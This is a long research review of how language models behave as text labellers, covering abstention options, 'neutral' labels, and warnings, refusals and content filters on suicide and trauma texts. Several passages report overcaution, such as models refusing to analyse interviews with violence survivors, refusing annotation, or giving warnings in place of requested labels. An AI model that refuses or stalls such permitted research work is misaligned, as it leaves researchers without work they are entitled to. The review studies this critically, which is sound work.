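Ling and colleagues then replaced "Unknown" with "Indeterminate", "I don't know" and two random words, "Triangular" and "Cerulean". Even the random words changed the share of abstentions by at most 6.2 points. They conclude that an extra option triggers abstention whatever its wording. However, the instruction still told the model to decide whether the conclusion was true, false or undetermined, so the model could match "Cerulean" to "undetermined" by elimination. One reply described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". A cleaner test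 would keep the original true-or-false instruction and add only the random word as an option.

Adding "Unknown" as an option lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on average on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine, general knowledge and reasoning, which already had four options. No model chose "Unknown" on more than 7.4% of the questions in any collection. The letters in front of the options don't explain the small effect, because presenting true, false and unknown as A, B and C made little difference to results on the logic puzzles. The effect might be small because the instruction in the four-option prompts did not mention undetermined answers, or because the questions were of a different type.

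In logic, "unknown" means that the facts neither prove nor rule out the conclusion. FLD and FOLIO both include such puzzles, which Ling and colleagues left out of the main test. A model that looks for a proof and finds none has some reason to conclude that none exists. When the researchers asked the models why they had answered "Unknown", the models attributed the answer to the puzzle itself rather than its difficulty in at least 94.6% of cases. Many of these "Unknown" answers may therefore have been mistaken claims about the facts, much as "neutral" can be a mistaken claim about a tweet. On 600 puzzles where "Unknown" was the correct answer, the models chose it 85.1% of the time.

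### Reasoning, training and model size

Ling and colleagues tested whether the models worked out the right answer and then discarded it. They gave the models' written reasoning to a smaller model that judges whether a text supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Across all the puzzles, this checker failed to find the correct answer in 34.4% of the reasoning texts when "Unknown" was not an option and 37.0% when it was. The reasoning thus changed much less than the final answers.

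The result is weaker for the puzzles where the models abstained. On those, the reasoning pointed to the correct answer 40.6% of the time and to the opposite answer 37.4% of the time, nearly an even split. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show the answer was present.

One of their examples has the same weakness. Its premises imply that Jack is human and that he is either a human or a phone, so the conclusion that he is an iPhone is false. GPT-5.4-nano reasoned that the premises didn't require Jack to be an iPhone, and answered "Uncertain". Ling and colleagues count this reasoning as having reached "False", but it shows only that the conclusion is unproven, so "Uncertain" fits it better.

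The evidence on training is more persuasive. In Olmo-3-7B, an open model, adding the option made "UNKNOWN" more likely relative to the other answers, mainly in the last 8 of the 33 layers that Ling and colleagues examined. The increase was much larger in the version with instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good responses, than in the version without further training. It was very small in a version trained only by reinforcement learning. Some increase was expected because the new prompt also included instructions on when to choose "UNKNOWN".

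Google's Gemma models showed a similar pattern. Instruction tuning made the two smallest more accurate but also made them abstain more on puzzles they should have answered. At 26 and 31 billion parameters, the tuned and untuned versions abstained at nearly the same rate, so larger models may be less prone to the problem. The three commercial models in the main test are inexpensive ones. They ran on a partner company's servers, where their performance was "very different" from that of the public versions, so the percentages in the table may not hold for the public versions.

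### How many answers the models knew

Ling and colleagues also told a model to choose true or false on the puzzles where it had abstained, and it was right about 66% of the time. They call the abstentions "a bias rather than an inability", but random guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share *k* of these puzzles and always gets those right, and that it guesses at random on the rest. Then

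$$k + \frac{1-k}{2} = 0.66, \qquad k = 2 \times 0.66 - 1 = 0.32$$

Out of 100 abstentions, the model could have answered 32 correctly without guessing and would have guessed the other 68, getting 34 of them right. More than half of the 66 correct answers would therefore be lucky guesses. An appendix to the paper contains the same calculation and describes 32% as a "strict lower bound" on the share of abstentions that were artefacts.

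This estimate could be wrong in either direction. If incomplete reasoning made the guesses right 60% of the time, *k* would be 15%. If the harder puzzles misled the model and its guesses were right 40% of the time, *k* would be 43%. Guesses also have even odds only if the model favours neither answer or if true and false are equally common among the abstentions. Ling and colleagues balanced only the full set, so the abstentions may not be balanced.

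The second request also told the model to "pay more attention" and that the problem could be reasoned out, which ruled out "Unknown" as a valid verdict. This help may have led the model to solve some puzzles for the first time on the second attempt, in which case 32% overstates how many it had already solved when it abstained.

The estimate varies from about 5% to 67% between models and collections. It is lowest for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, which abstained most. When the model had to choose an answer to the puzzles it abstained on, it was right 52.5% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Ling and colleagues still present this as the clearest case against genuine uncertainty, because the model abstained on more puzzles (69.4%) than it answered correctly without the option (61.9%), but the 61.9% includes lucky guesses.

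If the 32% estimate is right, the models knew the answer but abstained on about 11% of all puzzles, and abstained instead of guessing on about 23%. These numbers fit the paper's title, which allows for both genuine uncertainty and an artefact of the prompt. The claim of "a bias rather than an inability" fits only about a third of the abstentions.

### Warranted and unwarranted abstention

Models don't always choose an extra option, even when it is the right answer. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about a made-up person, building or event. For example, the tables might give different nationalities for the same person, with nothing to indicate which was right. The models could answer with either value or "Can't be answered".

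Eight of the 13 models gave "Can't be answered" an average probability below 10%. Only Qwen2.5 32B gave it more than 50%, at 59.4%. All 13 were instruction-tuned, so instruction tuning does not always make models abstain too much. But the models had to answer immediately and date from 2024 and 2025. A newer model that reasons before answering might abstain more often.

A good test needs both questions the model should answer and questions it shouldn't. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) built such a test, ArcticAbstain, from 194 questions about findings in Arctic research. Each question appears in two versions. The first lists the correct answer, three wrong ones and "I abstain from answering". The second replaces the correct answer with another wrong one, so abstaining is the only correct choice.

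Abstaining in the first version is a "false abstention", and picking an answer in the second is a "false commitment". Eight models answered each version three times with high reasoning effort. The last column of the table below gives each model's approximate accuracy on the first-version questions where it did not abstain, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Abstained, correct answer listed (%) | Abstained, correct answer missing (%) | Right when it answered (%) |
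|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0 | 74.1 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5 | 51.0 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3 | 47.5 | 68 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1 | 46.9 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4 | 10.3 | 59 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0 | 8.6 | 60 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2 | 2.1 | 58 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0 | 1.5 | 52 |

Astra abstained most often in the second version, where the correct answer was removed, but it also usually abstained in the first version, where the correct answer was available. The second version alone would therefore overstate its ability to detect a missing answer. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by an average of 5.05 points, and the increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1.

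The term "false abstention" can be too harsh, however, because it covers any skipped question whose correct answer was on the list, whether or not the model would have picked it. Astra was right on about 92% of the questions it answered, so it seems to have skipped mainly those it was less likely to get right. Sol answered almost every question and was right on 58% of those. This still gave it more correct answers in total, about 57% of all questions against Astra's 34%. Which model is preferable depends on how much worse a wrong label is than a missing one, and plain accuracy counts them the same.

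No Arctic expert checked the questions, and Wilcox and colleagues tried only one prompt. But the paired design would work for labelling too. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) uses a similar design for images, with "None of the above" as the extra option. When that was the only correct choice and the options left out the class names, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model, picked it for 3.8% of dog images.

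### "Neutral" and "unclear" in labelling tasks

The 19.8-point drop in the logic experiment is weak evidence of how much accuracy a sentiment study would lose by adding "unclear" as an answer. Anyone can check the answer to a logic puzzle, but labelling a tweet often requires judgement. The models in the logic experiment also wrote out their reasoning before answering, while many labelling prompts ask for only a label.

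Few studies have tested this directly. In *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025) had four small open models judge whether sentences were ableist towards autistic people. The models could answer "ableist", "not ableist" or "needs more context/unrelated" in one run, and only "ableist" or "not ableist" in another. They seemed to use the third label and "not ableist" interchangeably, often with similar explanations. DeepSeek 7B and Gemma-2 9B did notably better with two labels, while Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B showed near-perfect agreement with both sets of labels. The third label combined missing context with irrelevance, which may have added to the confusion.

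*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) reports that, in preliminary trials on questions without a consensus answer, GPT-4o was more likely to stay neutral when the prompt offered neutrality as an option. Without that option, it usually picked a side.

Other studies kept the list of labels fixed and show that models use the same list very differently. Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSoc-4D*, told four chat models to label Bengali social media comments "Neutral" if the sentiment was unclear. Human coders with the same instructions chose "Neutral" for 316 of 500 comments. ChatGPT chose it for 446, Gemini for 460 and Grok for 470, but Claude for only 173. Pramanik and colleagues attribute the three higher counts to the rule about unclear sentiment, but showing this would require a comparison with a prompt that lacks the rule. Claude's count also shows that the rule alone does not make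 a model choose "Neutral" more often than the human coders.

The same instructions made "No" the answer for doubtful cases of hate speech. Human coders found 46 hateful comments, Claude 26, Gemini 11, Grok 10 and ChatGPT 9. With "No" as the default, a comment the model was unsure about gets the same label as a harmless one, so later analysis of the labels can't separate them. An "unclear" label would at least distinguish them.

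*Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026) reports the opposite problem in Turkish shopping reviews. One review that annotators labelled neutral says, roughly, that the quality is average and that buyers should go a size up because the cut is narrow. Llama 3.1 8B labelled only 16.0% of the neutral reviews correctly and called 70.1% of them positive. Qwen3 32B labelled 31.2% correctly, and the best classifier trained on such reviews 60.8%. Leaving the neutral reviews out of the scoring raised Qwen3's accuracy from 77.3% to 90.8%. Karakaş and Şimşek did not run a new prompt for this comparison, so the gain shows how much easier the two-label task is but doesn't show how the model would behave if "neutral" were unavailable.

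Models can also rarely use an option meant only for abstaining. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) asked physicians and nine models to label answers to medical questions "correct" or "incorrect", or to choose "abstain" if they lacked the expertise to judge. Physicians abstained more often on questions they found difficult, but seven of the nine models abstained in at most 0.51% of their ratings, and two of the strongest never did. These options resemble "True", "False" and "Unknown", but the effect was very different, possibly because "abstain" described the rater's expertise, while "Unknown" in a logic puzzle describes the facts.

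The reliability of an "unclear" label also depends on how many texts are truly unclear. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) uses a collection of 2,974 comments for hate-speech labelling, and "unclear" was the human coders' main verdict on only 187 of them, or about 6%. If a model chose "unclear" as often as the models in the logic experiment chose "Unknown", for 85.1% of the unclear texts and 34.5% of the others, only about one in seven of its "unclear" labels would be warranted. Those rates probably don't apply to comments, but when few texts are unclear, even moderate overuse of the label means that most "unclear" labels are unwarranted.

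Researchers can measure the effect of allowing "unknown" or "neutral" on their own data by hand-labelling a sample that includes some texts their coders agree are unclear. They can then run the prompt with and without the extra label and count how many clear texts the model gives that label and how many unclear texts it puts in another category.

Removing the option can also force ambiguous texts into a category. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* warns that doing this, for example by coding every unclear case as "no", can raise agreement while making the labels less valid. The paper proposes reporting a range instead. If 300 of 1,000 posts are "yes", 600 are "no" and 100 are ambiguous, the share of "yes" lies between 30% and 40%. Disagreement between several models is an imperfect guide to which texts are ambiguous, but it can help researchers find them without reading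 every text.

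## Warnings and refusals on suicide and other sensitive texts

In the March 2023 test, Amin and colleagues ended their suicide prompt with "Do not show any warning after", but ChatGPT still gave warnings, which they attributed to the sensitive content of the posts. They did not report how many warnings it gave, or whether any replaced a "yes" or "no".

ChatGPT labelled 460 of the 496 posts correctly (92.7%). That means at most 36 replies lacked a label, but only if the researchers counted such replies as errors. Some of the warnings may also have been notices from the ChatGPT website instead of text from the model. These notices don't always replace the answer. *The Goldilocks Zone*, a comparison of how chatbots respond to suicide-related queries, found that ChatGPT's website flagged 17 of 30 exchanges as policy violations, yet 29 of the 30 replies contained supportive text.

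### How a quoted post can look like a message from its author

A labelling prompt often puts the researcher's question and the post in the same user message. A researcher might write "Is the writer of this post at risk of suicide? Answer yes or no," followed by "I don't see the point any more, and I doubt anyone would notice if I was gone." (The post is invented.) Most of this message is in the first-person words of someone in distress. Only the opening question and the quotation marks show that someone else is asking and wants a label.

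Developers train chat models to answer distressed people with support. For example, *PsychoSafe* (2026), a project on better refusals, fine-tunes a model on 7,019 pairs of a risky prompt and a reply written by people. One reply to a prompt about self-harm tells the user that "it already means a lot that you reached out" and gives the number of the American crisis line, 988. The training examples have no system prompt, so the model has only the user's message to go by. A model trained this way could learn to answer despairing first-person text with comfort and a phone number, even when the text is a quotation. This could plausibly explain the help messages in labelling studies, but confirming it would take an experiment with quoted and unquoted posts.

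A model can also treat a classification request as a request for harmful help. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that models declined 71% to 100% of harmful queries on suicide and self-harm, depending on the model, compared with 65% to 91% for hate and 40% to 88% for sexual content. The suicide percentages are consistent with a set of only 14 queries, so small differences between models mean little. In one example, a user asks for a substance to end their life. Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, apologises, declines on ethical grounds and recommends crisis hotlines in the same reply.

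Forum posts sometimes ask about suicide methods. One post from the Reddit forum SuicideWatch, which appears in a 2025 labelling study discussed below, does so while describing a past attempt. A researcher who asks a model to label the post also sends it the question about methods. Answering that question could do serious harm, but the label "high risk" contains no dangerous information. The model has to identify which of the two requests to answer.

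It is hard to predict which posts in a collection will trigger a warning or refusal, because models' caution does not rise steadily with the danger of a question. In a RAND study reported by Psychiatric News (2025), ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini declined every very-high-risk question and offered a general message about seeking help instead. They were less consistent at lower risk levels. ChatGPT directly answered 78% of the high-risk questions and 73% of the low-risk ones.

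### A warning beside a label and a warning in place of one

The reply "Yes. If you are struggling, you can call or text 988" is as useful to a researcher as a bare "yes" because it contains a label as well as a warning. If ChatGPT replies only "I'm so sorry you feel this way. Please call or text 988", the researcher has no label for that text.

Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) made a similar distinction in *Risk and Refusal* when they judged supportive replies to suicidal posts. If a reply dealt with what the person had written and also suggested a therapist or a crisis line, they counted it as engaged. If it only made the suggestion, they counted it as a deferral, which is one form of refusal. A search for phrases such as "seek help" or "988" would have put both kinds of reply in the same group. The equivalent for labelling is to record whether each reply contains a valid label and,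 separately, whether it contains a warning.

A warning beside a label can still cause extraction errors. "Yes. There is no shame in asking for help" contains both "yes" and "no", so a program that accepts a reply only if exactly one permitted label appears would reject this clear answer. If the warning comes first and the program caps replies at 20 tokens, the label may never appear. On a numerical scale, a warning can produce a false label. Many help messages include the phrase "open 24/7", which a program that looks for the first digit from 0 to 3 would read as risk level 2.

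On some sensitive topics, recent models hardly ever refuse and add warnings instead. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (Yu, Knox and Wang, 2026) asked six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, questions about 400 books. Half of the books had drawn formal complaints in American schools or libraries. Only 30 of the 40,800 replies (0.07%) were refusals. Warning language was 8 to 15 percentage points more common for the challenged books than for the others, depending on the model.

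The paper compares no older models, so it can't show the change over time that its subtitle, *From Refusal to Warning*, suggests. Its count of warnings is also probably too high, because the researchers searched for phrases such as "explicit" and "mature content". The largest gap, 19 points, came from a prompt that asked why a book had been challenged, and a reply may use "explicit" to give the reason rather than to warn the reader. The near absence of refusals may not hold for suicidal posts, because a question about a novel doesn't contain a plea from someone in danger.

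### Inconclusive replies in a 2023 suicide study

*ChatGPT for Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media* (Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman, 2023) includes an early count of missing labels. The researchers used gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, to rate the suicide risk of 172 Reddit users. Human annotators had rated 42 of them as no risk, 20 as low, 46 as moderate and 64 as high. The researchers merged each user's posts into one text. The prompt gave the annotators' definitions of the four levels, numbered 0 to 3, and ended "Only say number".

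Some replies contained no number, such as one that begins "As an AI, I cannot provide an assessment". Ghanadian and colleagues called the share of such replies the inconclusiveness rate and measured it at five temperatures. The other scores in the table cover only the users for whom the model gave a level. Precision is the share of the model's positive labels that are correct, and F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

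| Temperature | Inconclusive replies | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 (2.91%) | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 0.3 | 4 (2.32%) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 3 (1.71%) | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 2 (1.16%) | 0.64 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.35 |

The way temperature works may explain the falling number of inconclusive replies. The model divides every token's score by the temperature before it turns the scores into probabilities, so a low setting magnifies small differences between tokens. Suppose that for a borderline user, at temperature 1, the token "As" (the start of "As an AI, I cannot") has a probability of 0.30 and each of the four digits has 0.175, so the model gives a number 70% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises each probability to the tenth power and rescales the results, which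 lifts "As" to about 0.98. The model would then almost always decline, even though "As" was less than twice as likely as each digit at temperature 1. The numbers it gave at temperature 1 would be of little use, since all four levels were equally likely.

The counts are very small. At temperature 0.1, five replies out of 172 are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 7%. Even the change from five to none could be chance. If five users switch from no label to a label and none switch the other way, a standard paired test gives a p-value of 0.06. The steady decline over five temperatures makes a real effect more likely, but the evidence still comes from only a few people.

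All five inconclusive replies at temperature 0.1 were for users at low (two) or moderate (three) risk. Those levels make up 66 of the 172 users, so if risk level made no difference, the chance of all five falling there would be under 1%. If ChatGPT were reacting to dangerous content, the 64 high-risk users should have drawn the most inconclusive replies, but they drew none. The five replies look more like hedges about unclear cases than reactions to a dangerous topic, even though the quoted example is worded as a refusal.

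Ghanadian and colleagues argue that in suicide assessment, "I do not know" can be better than an unreliable answer. Including eight labelled examples in the prompt, two for each level, cut the inconclusive replies at temperature 0.1 to one (0.58%), perhaps because the examples showed the model that the answer is a number. One user had written about ups and downs, therapy, medication and trouble sleeping. The model gave no level for this text at first, but with the examples it answered "high risk", whereas the human experts had chosen "low risk".

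Whether no answer is better than a wrong one depends on how the missing answer is handled. If a clinician reads every unlabeled text, as could happen in the supervised use that Ghanadian and colleagues recommend, an inconclusive reply brings a difficult case to the clinician's attention. In a screening program that acts only on high scores, a missing score has the same effect as "no risk". The annotators found signs of genuine risk in three of the five users, and such a program would miss them without anyone noticing.

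The paper also describes a trade-off in which a lower temperature brings more inconclusive replies but better answers. If its accuracy figures are taken at face value, ChatGPT gave about 147 correct levels out of 167 at temperature 0.1 and 93 out of 172 at temperature 1. The five additional answers can't account for 54 fewer correct ones, so nearly all of the decline would have to come from users who got a level at both temperatures. For them, the higher setting made the choice of digit more random. A researcher could keep the low temperature and still press for a label when a reply is inconclusive.

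However, the scores don't fit a task with four classes. If recall is 1.00 on average over the four levels, the model found every user at every level, and accuracy must be 1.00 too, not 0.88. If the average is weighted by class size, recall must equal accuracy, as it does for the two trained classifiers in the same paper. Perhaps the scores treat one level as "positive" and the rest as "negative". With a recall of 1.00, all errors are then false alarms. If a share *q* of the users is positive,

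$$1 - \text{accuracy} = q\left(\frac{1}{P} - 1\right), \qquad q = \frac{0.12}{1/0.57 - 1} \approx 0.16$$

But no level or combination of levels contains 16% of the users. In a much smaller batch of 25 users, four of them positive, a program that found all four and raised three false alarms would get exactly the reported 0.88, 0.57, 1.00 and 0.73. The paper doesn't mention such a batch. The fall in F1 from 0.73 to 0.35 is therefore poor evidence of how well the model distinguished four levels of risk, and the comparison with the trained classifiers is also unreliable. This problem doesn't affect the inconclusiveness rate, which requires only counting replies.

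### Interviews with survivors of firearm violence

*Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher refusal rates. The researchers used two small open models from Meta, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, to analyse interviews with 21 Black men who had survived shootings or other violent injuries in the Washington, DC area. They mostly split the interviews, which lasted about an hour each, into passages of at most 256 tokens. Across 118 combinations of model, prompt and splitting method, the models refused 44% of requests on average, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points.

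The task was to find themes, which is more open than choosing from fixed labels. A typical prompt told the model that it was an African American Studies anthropologist analysing interviews to understand the experiences of gun violence survivors, and asked it to list the themes in an excerpt. Some prompts also asked for quotations to support each theme. To follow such a request, a model has to repeat descriptions of injuries, or a slur, in its reply, whereas a classifier only has to write "yes" or "no". The 44% is therefore not an estimate of how often these models would refuse to label the same passages.

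Violence was the most common reason given in the refusals. The models described the accounts as too graphic, declined to "discuss content that promotes or glorifies violence", or refused to sexualise or objectify survivors. Passages about sex and race also drew many refusals, although both topics were central to the original research. These reasons come from a keyword search of the refusals, in which "shot" counted towards guns and "man" towards gender. The search shows which words appeared in the refusals, but the reason a model gives for refusing may not be the actual cause.

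Explicit language and African American English, the dialect of many of the men, made refusals more likely. If a passage contained the n-word, a refusal was almost certain, even though the speakers did not use it as an insult. Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues did not test how much of this was due to the slur and how much to the dialect. They could have done so by running each passage again without the slur, and once more in standard English with the same content. Men who use the dialect may also have described more of the events that set off refusals. Whatever the cause, a researcher loses some speakers' words more often than others'. For some of the men, up to 65% of the interview was missing from the analysis.

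Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues stress that the models refused even though the prompts made the research purpose explicit. Most prompts did so, but one of the basic versions contained only the question about themes and the excerpt. Stating the purpose did not eliminate refusals, and because the paper gives a single average, readers can't tell whether it reduced them. With a standard deviation of 25 points, some combinations must have led to far fewer refusals than others, and a breakdown by prompt would show which.

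The usual quality scores did not reflect this loss. Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues compared the models' themes with those of human coders and found practically no correlation between the share of refused requests and the number of human themes the models identified. The best runs of both models matched all 11 of the coders' main themes at the first stage. An important theme tends to come up many times in an hour, so the models can find it in the passages they do process. Refusals matter more in labelling, because each text needs its own label and the labels of other texts can't replace a missing one.

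Llama models also declined some requests to choose from fixed answers. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) used several models as annotators of everyday moral rules, and Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3.1 8B refused more often than the rest, mostly on sensitive topics such as sexual conduct or mental health. Since the 405B model is about 50 times as large as the 8B one, small model size probably doesn't fully explain the refusals in the interview study.

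### Answering a suicidal post instead of labelling it

The most detailed recent figures on suicidal posts come from Goel and colleagues, who asked eight models to reply to the people who wrote them. Their basic prompt told the model to be a helpful and empathetic assistant and to respond to the post "with kindness, clarity, and helpful information". They used 1,504 posts from SuicideWatch, 1,500 from a collection for detecting self-harm and 243 from X. They used GPT-5-nano to judge the replies. The category "any refusal" covered explicit refusals, deferrals to other people or services, and general sympathy that ignored what the person had written.

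Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, had the highest rates, between 20.9% and 28.4% depending on the collection. Llama 3.1 8B followed with 9.5% to 18.9%, and GPT-4o-mini with 3.3% to 7.0%. The other five models stayed between 0.4% and 2.9%.

Goel and colleagues also varied the information in the prompt. One version added labels, such as "loneliness" or "burdensomeness", that a separate classifier had assigned to the SuicideWatch posts. For the other two collections, the label was a human annotator's note that the post concerned self-harm. Another version added a protocol, developed by the researchers with clinicians, that gave instructions for three levels of concern. A third added both. The table gives the rate of any refusal on the SuicideWatch posts, in percent, for five of the models.

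| Model | Basic prompt | With labels | With clinicians' guidance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 21.5 | 18.6 | 10.7 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Not all refusals were explicit. GPT-4o-mini never said that it could not help, and all of its refusals were deferrals or general sympathy. When Phi-4-mini received labels with the posts from X, its explicit refusals fell from 19.3% to zero, but its overall refusal rate fell only from 28.4% to 26.7% because most of the explicit refusals were replaced by replies that avoided the person's situation in other ways. A researcher who searched only for sentences like "I can't assist" would have wrongly concluded that the labels eliminated refusals.

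Replies could get worse even when refusals fell. A second judge checked each reply for 29 faults, including failing to notice the person's distress and giving wrong information about support services. When the prompt included labels, 56.7% of GPT-4o-mini's replies to SuicideWatch posts had at least one fault, up from 39.4%, and 71.8% of Llama's did, up from 55.5%. The clinicians' guidance lowered that share to between 2.2% and 5.2% for all eight models. The effect of the labels is hard to isolate because the prompt that contained them also described the assistant as "safety-aware" and told it not to mention the labels.

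These percentages don't measure how often a model refuses to classify a text. Goel and colleagues wanted a reply that acknowledges the person and, in a crisis, gives the number of a crisis line and asks whether they are safe, so a model that wrote only "yes" would have failed that test badly. In a labelling study, the caring reply fails because the program finds no label in it. The prompts differ too, since "respond with kindness" encourages the kind of text that "answer yes or no" is meant to prevent.

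The guidance did include a classification step. When the prompt contained the guidance without the labels, the model had to assess the risk "silently", choose one of three levels, and follow the instructions for that level without mentioning it. The levels never appeared in the output, so the experiment can't show how often the models chose correctly or would have stated a level if asked. Skill at classifying risk doesn't guarantee skill at responding to it, or vice versa. *Between Help and Harm*, an evaluation of five models on messages about mental health crises, found that a model can recognise a crisis and still answer it badly.

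### Suicide labelling with newer models

Studies that use newer models to label suicide risk tend to report how accurate the labels are, but not how often a model gave a warning or refusal instead of a label. In *Evaluating LLM Reasoning for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, Patil, Tao and Gedhu (2025) had five models rate 1,200 SuicideWatch posts from 0 (unrelated to suicide) to 6 (a past attempt or preparation for one). The models were o3-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet, Pixtral Large and a version of Llama. Their accuracy ranged from 59.6% for Gemini to 73.3% for Claude. Patil, Tao and Gedhu don't report a refusal rate or explain how they would have scored a reply without a number.

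The prompt asked for a fixed data format with a short reason for each of six clinical questions and a whole number for severity, which left no place for a warning. The paper prints all five models' replies to three posts, including the one with the past attempt and the question about methods. Every model filled in the form for that post, and none of the printed replies contains a help message or a refusal. Three models chose level 6. Llama chose 5 and Gemini chose 4, apparently misapplying the scale. Gemini noted a "previous suicide attempt" under one question but wrote "no current prep" under the question about attempts, which also covers past ones.

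*Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* used GPT-4o mini to decide whether text that teenagers had typed on their phones contained suicide-related language. The researchers tried prompts without labelled examples but dropped them because they did not separate suicidal language well enough from signs of depression or anxiety. The final prompt included eight examples and required a yes-or-no value in a fixed format.

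No one appears to have published a refusal rate for suicide-risk labelling with a leading model of 2026. Three printed replies from each of five older models are too few to show that the rate is near zero, and Goel and colleagues' figures are for a different task. A team that already has labelled posts could easily measure the rate by counting, for each model, how many replies contain a label alone, a label with a warning, a warning alone or a refusal. Including news reports about suicide would help show whether the topic or the first-person voice triggers the warnings and refusals. The team could also send some posts without a labelling request, to check whether the replies that lack a label resemble what the model would write to the post's author.

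## Content filters and provider rules outside the model

Amin and colleagues wrote in the prompt that ChatGPT should not give warnings about suicidal posts, but they still got them. This may be because some of the warnings came from the ChatGPT website instead of the model, but the paper doesn't make this clear. Its methods section mentions warnings "in the responses of ChatGPT". Its acknowledgements discuss OpenAI's usage policy on self-harm and mention posts that "triggered a related warning by ChatGPT".

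### From the prompt to the screen

A service built around a chat model can run other software before and after the model. For example, a researcher might send a despairing forum post and ask whether its writer is at risk. The table shows five stages this request could pass through. A service may lack some of them, and an API has no display stage because it returns data to a program.

| Stage | What can happen | What the researcher gets |
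|---|---|---|
| Check of the input | A filter rates the post as self-harm content and stops the request | An error and no label |
| Choice of model | A router passes the request to a different model | An ordinary reply from a model the researcher did not choose |
| Generation | The model writes a label, hedge, warning or refusal | The model's own text |
| Check of the output | A filter stops a reply that discusses suicide | An error, or a reply that breaks off |
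| Display | The app adds a help message | A notice outside the reply |

### Errors and written refusals

In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) counted the errors and explicit written refusals that models returned when asked to repeat Wikipedia articles. They collected 3,121 articles on 421 social issues, from gun policy to censorship in China, and fixed the version of each one. In the summer of 2025 they repeatedly sent the articles to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chat model, preceded by the words "repeat after me:". DeepSeek also received Chinese translations. They expected few errors or refusals because encyclopedia articles rarely break a provider's rules.

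DeepSeek often returned only an error with the code 400 and the message "Content Exists Risk". The error's type was "invalid_request_error", although the request had the correct format. A program that sorts errors by code or type would therefore record a content block as the researcher's technical mistake. GPT-5 also sometimes returned a 400 error. Its message began with "Invalid prompt" and gave safety as the reason, but OpenAI's list of API errors did not include it. When GPT-4.1 declined a request, it always did so in ordinary sentences.

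An error of this kind suggests that a check outside the model stopped the reply, while a sentence such as "I can't repeat that" suggests that the model itself refused. Neither sign is certain, since a service could replace a blocked reply with a stock sentence. The error also doesn't show whether the filter blocked the prompt or the reply, unless part of the reply arrived first.

Sending the same text again can help distinguish a filter's block from a model's refusal, because a fixed filter should treat the text the same way each time, while a model's reply can vary. Across the summer's runs, GPT-4.1 refused 173 articles on some dates but not on others, compared with 7 for DeepSeek in English. But a model can also refuse consistently. When Dai and colleagues sent the article "History of abortion" another 100 times, they got 100 refusals.

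### What OpenAI's moderation tool flags

OpenAI offers developers a separate model that checks text and images for harmful content. Its documentation page, *Moderation* (undated, online in August 2026), lists 13 categories, including three for self-harm. One covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, such as suicide or eating disorders. Another covers speakers who say they are harming themselves or intend to, and the third covers instructions and encouragement. The hate category covers content that expresses, incites or promotes hate based on characteristics such as race, religion or disability. Hateful content about other groups, such as chess players, counts as harassment. The model gives each category a score from 0 to 1 and a yes-or-no flag.

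The category for speakers' intentions is close to the question used in a suicide-labelling study. If a service blocked every text with that flag, most of the missing labels would be for posts whose gold label is "yes". The first category is even broader because it includes the word "depicts", so a news report about a suicide could fit it.

Developers can request moderation scores along with a reply, but a flag does not block the reply by itself. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block. It also warns that a refusal can be flagged if it discusses harmful content. A researcher could save the scores and check whether texts the model did not label tend to have high scores. Such a link would not prove that a filter caused the missing labels, because the model itself may react to the same words.

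The tool is also a text classifier, and it makes mistakes. OpenAI reports in its information for developers that extra training examples improved an earlier version's detection of hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, on a measure where 1 is perfect. In Dai and colleagues' tests, a newer version flagged 2.4% of the Wikipedia entries, and violence accounted for 81.5% of the flagged content. One flagged passage described the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

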